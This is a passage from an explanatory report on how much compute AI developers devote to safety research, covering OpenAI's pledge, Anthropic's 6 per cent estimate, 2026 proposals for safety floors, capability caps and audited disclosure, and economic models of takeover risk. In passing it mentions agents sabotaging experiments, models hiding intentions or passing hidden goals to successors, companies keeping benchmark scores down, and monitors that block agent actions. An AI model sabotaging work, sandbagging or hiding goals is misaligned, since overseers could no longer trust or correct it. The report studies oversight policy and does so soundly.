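The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to controlling superintelligence, so compute that OpenAI used to filter harmful requests to ChatGPT would be safety spending but not obviously part of "this effort". OpenAI also introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and people close to the company seem to have assumed that the compute was for the team.

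The pledge is much easier to meet on the broader reading, since almost any laboratory with a popular product uses a good deal of compute for screening and testing. To check whether OpenAI met the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much compute went to safety, what OpenAI counted as safety and which total it measured the 20 per cent against.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still honour the version of the pledge that left most of the compute until the end. In a year when capacity is 27 times the 2023 level, providing 20 per cent of 2023's compute would mean giving safety researchers all of OpenAI's machines for less than three days.

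### How Anthropic measured its share

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic also measured the share of its research done by AI and how well it oversees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The 6 per cent is safety research's share of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out a separate pool of compute that runs misuse classifiers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

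These choices could make a large difference. If work with both purposes took another 10 per cent of research compute, a company that counted it as safety would report 16 per cent instead of 6. Anthropic chose the stricter definition, which a company that only wanted to look good would have avoided. Its own staff or systems presumably still had to decide which projects were purely for safety.

However, the denominator leaves out the compute that serves customers, which makes the percentage higher. If research used half of the company's compute that week, safety research used about 3 per cent of the total.

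A single week may also be unrepresentative, because training a large model takes a lot of compute for a limited time. If a laboratory's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, their share is 6 per cent in a week when a big training run brings capability research to 94 units. Their share rises to almost 11 per cent in a quieter week when capability research uses 50 units.

### Does safety research need less compute?

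Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share is not a direct measure of the company's effort on safety. Looking for deceptive behaviour in a finished model, for example, takes far fewer chips than training its successor. The share of research staff working on safety might be a better guide to how seriously Anthropic takes the work.

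The compute measure also comes from a debate about slowing AI down. Westover and Sheffield, who propose a definition of capability work for such a slowdown, treat any activity that uses little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on capability research, where the big training runs matter most, but it makes the measure much less informative about safety research if a lot of useful safety research uses little compute.

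However, the caveat gets weaker as AI takes over research, because a company that replaces a human safety researcher with AI agents spends money on computing instead of a salary. OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on this switch, and Anthropic has already partly made it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

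To estimate the 26 per cent, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how the work in each category was done, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. The figure therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. But even if the true figure is only half as high, AI is doing a growing part of research, and that work requires compute. Safety teams with little compute would also get little help from AI, which would make their low share of compute harder to justify.

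Some safety work falls largely outside research. Anthropic has a monitoring system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Checking a billion decisions takes computing power, while looking at 50 transcripts a week takes very little staff time. The share of research compute spent on safety does not show whether that computing power or staff time is enough.

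### The disputed 12 per cent

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12 per cent, but press reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety gets 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research uses 12 per cent of all Anthropic's research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety's share.

Both versions are arithmetically possible. If IT之家's is right, safety makes up 12 per cent of AI-driven research but 6 per cent of Anthropic's research overall, so the safety share might rise as AI does more of the work. AI-driven research could then use at most half of research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6 per cent of the total.

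EconoTimes' version fits better with the uses Anthropic discussed for its measurements, which included reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A company would need to know safety's share for the first and the agents' share for the second, and in EconoTimes' version those are 6 and 12 per cent. This is not conclusive, but it is a good reason not to quote 12 per cent as Anthropic's safety share. The 6 per cent figure is the same in both reports.

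### What 6 per cent is worth

To convert the percentage into dollars, one must know how Anthropic divides its compute between research and customers. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but not to separate safety research from the rest. If research took between 30 and 70 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 6 per cent of the research portion would be roughly $180 million to $420 million. This estimate assumes that the July week was typical of the quarter, and it excludes staff costs.

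If half of Anthropic's 2023 compute spending went to research, 6 per cent of that half was about $13 million. At a constant 6 per cent, the safety compute budget would have grown roughly 90 times by 2026, whereas a pledge like OpenAI's would have kept it at $13 million.

Planned spending is much larger. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to a report on its filing for a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Assuming again that half of the lower figure goes to research, 6 per cent of that half would be about $17 billion. Cutting the share to 3 per cent would save $8.5 billion, so the temptation to cut it will grow with the budget.

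Chips are probably a tighter constraint than cash. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand. But any chip the company uses for safety research is one it can't use to serve customers or train a stronger model.

### Who could hold Anthropic to a share

The 6 per cent is an estimate of what Anthropic did in one week, and the company has a good deal of freedom to change it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't require them to spend a particular percentage on safety, and they could defend a share well above or below 6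 per cent.

A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the company's board, while a separate firm owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed more for good governance than for AI safety. If that is right, the founders largely decide the safety share.

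Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He describes the core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to put additional chips into capability research. But management might intend to spend heavily on safety and still not dwell on it in a prospectus, which is written for investors.

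Outside checks may help. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the compute share. That would go further than OpenAI did in 2023, when even the team that was supposed to receive the compute did not know how to calculate what it was due. But the arrangement is voluntary, so it would still fall short of the audited disclosure that Larsen and Dean want from every major developer.

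### Comparing the figures

| Figure | Share of what | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Aligning superintelligent AI, over four years | Pledge |
| 1–2% | OpenAI's compute | The Superalignment team | Reported by The New Yorker, according to daily.dev |
| About 6% | Anthropic's research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers | Company estimate |
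| At least 33% | AI research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use | Target proposed in 2023 |

Anthropic's 6 per cent and the share that OpenAI's team reportedly received are not good grounds for ranking the companies. Anthropic's figure looks three to six times as high, but the gap is smaller if both are shares of all compute. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research, its figure falls to 3 per cent. OpenAI's figure covers only one team, so its company-wide share was higher if any other group there did safety work. The two figures are also more than two years apart.

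Most other developers have published no figures that could be added to the table. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that laboratories would need common methods and independent verification before anyone could compare their figures. Anthropic's own trend would be easier to establish. If it repeated the July measurement with the same definitions, preferably over several months to smooth out large training runs, outsiders could see whether safety research was keeping its share as the compute budget grew. Anthropic has said it hopes to keep publishing such data and would expect the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down.

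## Proposals of 2026 to require a minimum share of compute for safety

Every AI developer, including Anthropic, can change its safety share whenever it likes. In the second half of 2026, several researchers proposed rules that would limit that freedom. They were responding to an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. In this debate, pacing AI means delaying when it reaches a given level of capability. The letter was mainly about AI systems that do AI research, because they could speed up progress so much that safety work would fall behind.

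### Floors for customers and for published safety research

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring a company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. A company with 100,000 identical chips could therefore use no more than 5,000 for capability research. The group offered these percentages as examples and called the plan tentative.

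The safety floor would give safety 25 of every 30 units of research compute, or 83 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in Anthropic's estimate for July. Safety would get five times as much compute as capability research, well beyond one-to-one matching. Most of the slowdown would come from the customer floor, which alone would limit all research to 30 per cent of compute. The customer floor would also let companies keep earning revenue. The plan would bar them from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, because serving customers might otherwise feed back into capability research. Gan has modelled whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

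A minimum share of compute for safety normally requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expected regulators to do this badly, because they would know less than the companies and because most research would probably mix safety with capability. It proposed instead that companies publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would enforce the rule by checking that companies had published the work, and would not have to judge its purpose.

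The drawback is that published research may be less relevant. Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether its newest model hides its intentions. The most informative experiment would use that model and the laboratory's production code, but publishing the code could reveal how the model works. The laboratory might use an older model instead, and the findings might not apply to the new one. Some results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

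The group therefore suggested starting with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies could withhold some material from the start, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure that any advance in capability was still published. The government would raise the floor towards 25 per cent only once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability research. In its modelling, the group assumed that the 25 per cent would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on them directly, doubling the capability research that the rule appears to allow.

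Publication also doesn't make the research good. A company could meet its quota by running and publishing large, uninformative experiments. The AI Futures Project considered an alternative in which auditors confirm that the compute goes to safety and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights. This would allow secret work on the newest models, but the auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

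### Audited disclosure, then a cap on capability research

By November the group was concentrating on a different plan, in which companies would first disclose how they use their compute and then limit the share that goes to capability research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that disclosure should come first because a company can evade almost any limit on AI development if it has computing power that auditors cannot see. This is true even of rules that don't mention compute, because a company could switch off a required safeguard on hidden machines. Lifland wants to limit everyday research as well as large training runs. If a company only postponed its training runs, better methods would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed.

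Under the disclosures Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an independent auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 non-capability projects, with bigger projects more likely to appear. The figures would first go into the safety frameworks that developers publish under California law, and later into financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

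Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap by moving compute away from capability research at the company in their sample disclosure:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

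Customers receive 32 of the 45 percentage points that capability research loses, and safety research receives 7. But safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 37 per cent, mainly because capability research shrinks so much. The new share is above the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2023. The example assumes that the company expands every other active use by about the same factor, but a cap alone would not require this. A company could give all the freed compute to customers, leave safety research at 4 per cent of total compute and still comply.

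Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

They also think their basic disclosure method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies want to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, an auditor could easily distinguish a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research from one that uses 20 per cent, but could not tell whether a company was meeting a 5 per cent safety floor or using no compute for safety. A large cut to capability research would therefore be easier to enforce than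 a small minimum for safety.

Some supporters of disclosure would keep it voluntary. In a report for the think tank IFP, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and commercial use. They would limit legal mandates to information about how companies manage risk. Voluntary disclosure would still inform the public, but companies could withhold embarrassing figures.

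### Telling capability research from safety research

A cap on capability research requires a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a good definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still work if companies reorganise or rename their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that passes would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it because companies could then not use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because it would also limit public access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their own definition excludes "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, though they would consider dropping these exclusions if it proved too hard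 to judge what qualifies.

Many ordinary activities are hard to place:

- **Training a model to follow instructions.** The model becomes less likely to do something its users did not want, but it also becomes a better research assistant.
- **Monitoring AI agents that write research code.** A monitor can catch an agent sabotaging an experiment. It also allows the company to trust more agents with more of its research.
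- **Testing whether a model can do AI research alone.** The result may be an important warning, but capability researchers could use the same test to measure their progress.
- **Answering customers' questions.** This is product use, but if the company trains a later model on the conversations, it also contributes to capability. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure marks this portion separately.

Larsen and Dean count work with any positive effect on capability as capability research, so all four could fall under the cap. This makes relabelling harder, but it could also reduce safety work. A company allowed to spend 20 per cent of its compute on capability research would have to use that 20 per cent for both instruction training and the training of stronger models. If the company cares more about staying ahead, it will cut the work that mainly improves safety.

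A strict definition is still better for a cap, because a cap is meant to slow capability research and each loophole makes it less effective. For a safety floor, the same definition could be harmful, because some of the most useful safety work also makes models work better, and a company could not count that work towards the floor. The company might instead fill its quota with research that doesn't help build better models and does little to help control them. The August plan's publication rule avoids this problem because a company can count all the dual-purpose work it publishes.

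### A share that rises with capability

A writer using the name ptd posted *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026. ptd wants companies to commit 25 per cent of compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a larger share as the models improve further. Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into one score, so models can be compared even after the best ones have nearly perfect marks on the older tests. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 200 is not twice as capable as one that scores 100.

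The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power. ptd cites sources that put safety at 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, at least, and takes the midpoint. The score of 205 seems to come from comparing the damage caused by accidents and attacks. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. The length of the tasks that AI could complete used to double with every 5-point increase, so ptd assumes that danger doubles every 5 points too.

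The increase from 169 to 205 is 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147. Multiplying the hack's cost by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the cost of Chernobyl. On these assumptions, an AI system that scores 205 could do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident, and its developer should spend the same share on safety as a nuclear plant does.

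This reasoning depends almost entirely on the doubling rule, which ptd admits is heavily simplified and inaccurate. A loss of $4.5 billion must double about 7.3 times to match the loss from Chernobyl, so the threshold would be 191 if danger doubles every 3 points and 242 if it doubles every 10. A model that can complete a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The two losses also differ in kind, since a theft mostly transfers money to the thief while a nuclear accident destroys property and health.

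A more basic problem with the nuclear comparison is that the safety share of a plant's capital cost goes to equipment that protects that plant, such as containment structures and emergency cooling. The closest equivalents at an AI company are the classifiers and monitors that protect a model in use. Anthropic counts these separately from safety research, as do Larsen and Dean. Nuclear designers also work to safety requirements rather than a budget share, and the share is whatever it costs to meet them. Regulators would not let a plant operate if it spent 25 per cent on poor safety equipment. The comparison does show that an industry can operate with a safety share of that size, but it supports regulating by a safety standard more than by a spending rule.

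A trigger tied to capability still has an advantage over one tied to a date, because nobody knows when AI will reach a given level. Fist and colleagues cite estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, 7.2 doublings would take about four years. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. If that continued, Anthropic's models might reach 205 in about two years. A capability trigger would also give companies a reason to keep their scores down, as the AI Futures Project warned when it suggested using the index to adjust its own floors. It thought auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and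 seeing whether its score jumped.

ptd concedes that 25 per cent is obviously not enough. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything at a score of about 210, just 5 points later. The argument for the proposal is political. Companies might accept a modest commitment with a clear trigger now, and the institutions they built to meet it could later enforce something stricter.

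### Ceilings on risk

In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run limit on risk would be better than any minimum share of compute for safety. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely a company's planned activities were to cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below the limit.

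The group based its example of 1 per cent a month on rough guesses. It supposed that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover, and that a limit could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each took a 1 per cent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after 17 months and 60 per cent after 30, so a slowdown could increase the total risk if the monthly limit stayed the same. The group called its limit "enormously high" and compared it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

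Its main objection to a constant share of compute is that most of the extra time comes too early. Suppose AI development would spend 12 months in a relatively safe stage and then 2 months in a very dangerous one. A rule that halves the speed throughout adds 12 months to the safe stage but only 2 to the dangerous one. The extra time would be worth more later, when mistakes are more serious and AI systems are better able to help with safety research. A share that rises with capability, as ptd proposes, would partly solve this problem.

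A minimum share also gives companies little reason to take precautions that don't involve research. If a company catches a model trying to pass its hidden goals on to its successor, it should withdraw the model and find out what went wrong, but it gains nothing under the rule by doing so if it has already met its compute floor. Under a risk ceiling, the company would have to reduce the danger before continuing. It might also choose a less efficient but safer type of model, or pay for closer monitoring, because either would lower its assessed risk.

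The same plan lists serious weaknesses in risk ceilings. The assessors would need to be competent, and companies would press them to report low numbers. A monthly ceiling might not reward safety research that takes years to produce results. A government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies equally to all companies and makes corruption easier to detect.

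By December these practical concerns mattered more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers capping research compute to blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, and cites a post arguing that pacing through safety cases is not the right approach "right now". This is compatible with the August plan, which had already said that a risk ceiling would need more preparation. Until someone can measure the risk with reasonable accuracy, a crude limit that auditors can check is more practical.

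### Conditional reallocation and waiting periods

Fist and colleagues would not set a minimum share either. They want the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or into research that makes further automation safer, which could include helping society withstand AI-enabled attacks. They also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, which would raise safety spending without a quota.

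This approach imposes no burden if the dangers never appear. But a company could respond to a crossed threshold by putting everything into new products, and safety research would gain only time. The report also leaves open how the government should want companies to divide the resources, and whether it should try to influence the division. The report acknowledges that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

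Anthropic's chief executive also wants to gain time, but by slowing capability growth. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow this growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This reverses the usual argument about safety budgets. If extra money cannot speed up safety research enough, a company can only keep safety research from falling behind by slowing capability research.

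In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and government power to block dangerous models. It also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. Liability would give companies a financial reason to spend on safety beyond the legal minimum. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

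Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge, which covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety researchers could therefore use a new model two weeks before capability researchers do, which a larger share of compute alone would not allow. But the pledge restricts research by its aim, a looser test than Larsen and Dean's. A team could work on instruction-following during the two weeks and say, perhaps sincerely, that its aim was safety.

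The waiting period would probably not delay AI by much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other.

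In its August plan, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, as an alternative to its compute floors. The group expected this age limit to slow AI progress less than the floors at low levels of capability and more at high levels, when it thought extra time would be most valuable. The limit would not guarantee safety researchers any compute, so the group suggested that the government could combine it with a safety floor.

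## What economic models say about how much to spend, and when

Most of the 2026 proposals start with a percentage of compute and leave open how much safer that would make AI. Several economists have instead started from the danger and asked how much is worth spending to reduce it. Their models have to assume how much risk safety research removes, but they show which assumptions lead to a safety budget that grows with capability.

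### When the need for safety work keeps growing

The "safety tax" is the extra cost of making a technology safe, beyond the cost of making it work. It can change as the technology improves. A safety tax function gives the safety level S needed to keep the risk acceptable at each capability level C. If we measure both C and S by the total invested so far, the tax rate is S divided by C.

Some problems need to be solved only once, and S levels off after someone finds the solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, made it possible to send data reliably over noisy lines, and they add little overhead to each new system. Computer security needs continuing work because new kinds of software keep giving attackers new ways in, so S rises for as long as C does.

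The table gives five invented cases that all start with the same tax rate of 50 per cent.

| How the need for safety grows | S when C is 100 | S when C is 1,000 | S when C is 10,000 | Final tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once, for 200 in total | 50 | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| Solved once, plus upkeep of 5% of C | 50 | 250 | 700 | 7% |
| Rises with the square root of C | 50 | 158 | 500 | 5% |
| Rises in proportion to C | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50% |
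| Rises faster than C (C to the power 1.5) | 50 | 1,581 | 50,000 | 500% |

Safety spending has to grow indefinitely only if some of the problem changes with the technology. In the first row, a developer that has spent 200 has no reason to spend more, however large its capability budget becomes. But even a problem that never goes away doesn't necessarily justify a constant safety share, which fits only the fourth row. In the third row, the need for safety keeps rising while the tax rate falls by 90%.

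AI safety probably includes problems of both kinds. A reliable way to tell whether a model is lying might also work on its successors, while preventing misuse looks more like computer security. The tax rate could also peak partway through development, because weak systems need few precautions and a mature technology mainly needs upkeep. A developer that spends a fixed share on safety would then have to set that share at the peak rate, and would overspend the rest of the time.

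AI can also change its own tax rate by doing research. The rate falls if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, and rises if capability research benefits first, perhaps just as the systems become dangerous.

### Jones's estimate from the value of a life

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) avoids the question of how S depends on C. Jones starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they assess safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's national income per person (about $85,000 in the United States). But the payment protects decades of life, and if the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people can spread the cost over that time, to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of national income a year.

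This would be a fair price for removing the whole risk with certainty. Real spending might remove only a little of it, so Jones adds a term for effectiveness:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a v of about 180. If δ is 1 per cent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. An η of 0.01 is very modest, since 1 per cent more spending would reduce a 1 per cent risk only to 0.9999 per cent.

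Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. That spending share is far above 1.8 per cent mainly because the baseline assumptions imply an η of about 0.28.

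| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
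| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety research can justify either more spending or less. If spending a year's income on it would remove 50 per cent of the removable risk instead of 20 per cent, spending should rise from 7.2 to 15.8 per cent of income. If it would remove 80 per cent, spending should fall back to 12.5 per cent, because a smaller sum would then remove most of that risk.

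Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33 per cent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Making spending one-fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to reduce the best amount to zero. The case for a very large budget therefore depends heavily on the effectiveness of spending, which is the least certain number in the model.

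The size of the risk is also disputed, but Jones may have been cautious about it. The random runs cap the risk at 2 per cent, while Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Allowing risks of up to 10 per cent raises the average answer to 20.7 per cent.

The formula does not include capability spending, so if AI companies doubled their budgets and the risk stayed the same, the recommended safety budget would not change. Even if risk rose in step with capability spending, safety spending should rise more slowly. In the table, a fourfold increase in risk, from 0.5 to 2 per cent, raises the recommended safety budget by a factor of only 2.8.

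The sums are also much larger than any company's safety budget. One per cent of US national income is about $290 billion, roughly seven times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its late-2026 rate. Jones's estimate supports a large public effort, but it can't be used to work out how a laboratory should divide its chips between safety and capability.

### Gan's model of a laboratory's compute

That division is the subject of Gan's model, which covers a single laboratory during a period of rapid progress. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratory gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

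x + s + i = 1

The reference case is the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, with shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and it grows at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and Gan assumes that it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is one half, so halving the share of compute used for capability research slows progress by only about 29 per cent. The period then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because the slower laboratory has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

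Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. At the reference share, half of what the laboratory learns needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the danger builds up with every month that an AI model of a given strength is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the laboratory makes it. If the total danger over the whole period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the reference case this probability is 75 per cent, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario and treats as the top of a range. Gan also tests 25 per cent.

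A regulator then tries to make the probability as low as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have received during the period, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

| Policy | Risk if the reference case is 75% | Risk if the reference case is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% of compute | 75% | 25% |
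| Safety gets a constant 14.8%, taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| Safety gets more at first and less later, taken from customers | 51% | 14% |

The falls from 75 to 51 per cent and from 25 to 14 per cent show the same result, because front-loading, or giving safety a larger share early on, cuts H by almost half in both cases.

The best front-loaded policy starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces the share in steps. It reaches the 5 per cent minimum when F is 0.5, which happens about 15 months into the 18-month period because progress accelerates. A simpler policy, which gives safety 25.8 per cent of compute for about 12 months and 5 per cent after that, does nearly as well, at 52 per cent. Total compute grows so fast that the laboratory ends the period with about 55 per cent more safety compute than it had at the start, despite the much smaller share.

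These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, based on Gan's interpretation of another judgment from the same scenario. If safety research were half as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk at full speed would be 94 per cent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent would lower it only to 88 per cent. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, perhaps because the most advanced AI helps to align its successors. If the danger instead continued at its final level until further safety research reduced it, the same policy would leave the risk above 99 per cent.

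### When customers or capability research should pay

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service somewhat but keeps AI development on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each stage but also prolongs the danger at that stage. In Gan's baseline, the extra time outweighs the prolonged danger, so each unit of compute moved to safety from capability research reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than a unit moved from customers.

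But customers lose from a delay too, because they wait longer for the finished system and for the chips that capability research no longer needs. If nearly all of those chips can serve customers straight away, customers lose a lot from delay, and the compute for extra safety should come from their share. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, they lose much less, and capability research should also give up some compute. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5 per cent of compute after development ends.

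Where additional safety compute should come from also depends on the share of compute already going to capability research. When that share is above 64 per cent, taking some of it away causes little delay, so capability research should contribute whatever compute customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 73 per cent for everything else, and Gan concludes that additional safety compute should come from capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73 per cent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so capability research alone might be below 64 per cent.

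The case for slowing research also gets stronger as customers give up more compute, because each further cut takes away a more valuable use. The table shows the lowest risk Gan found for each of three limits on customers' losses.

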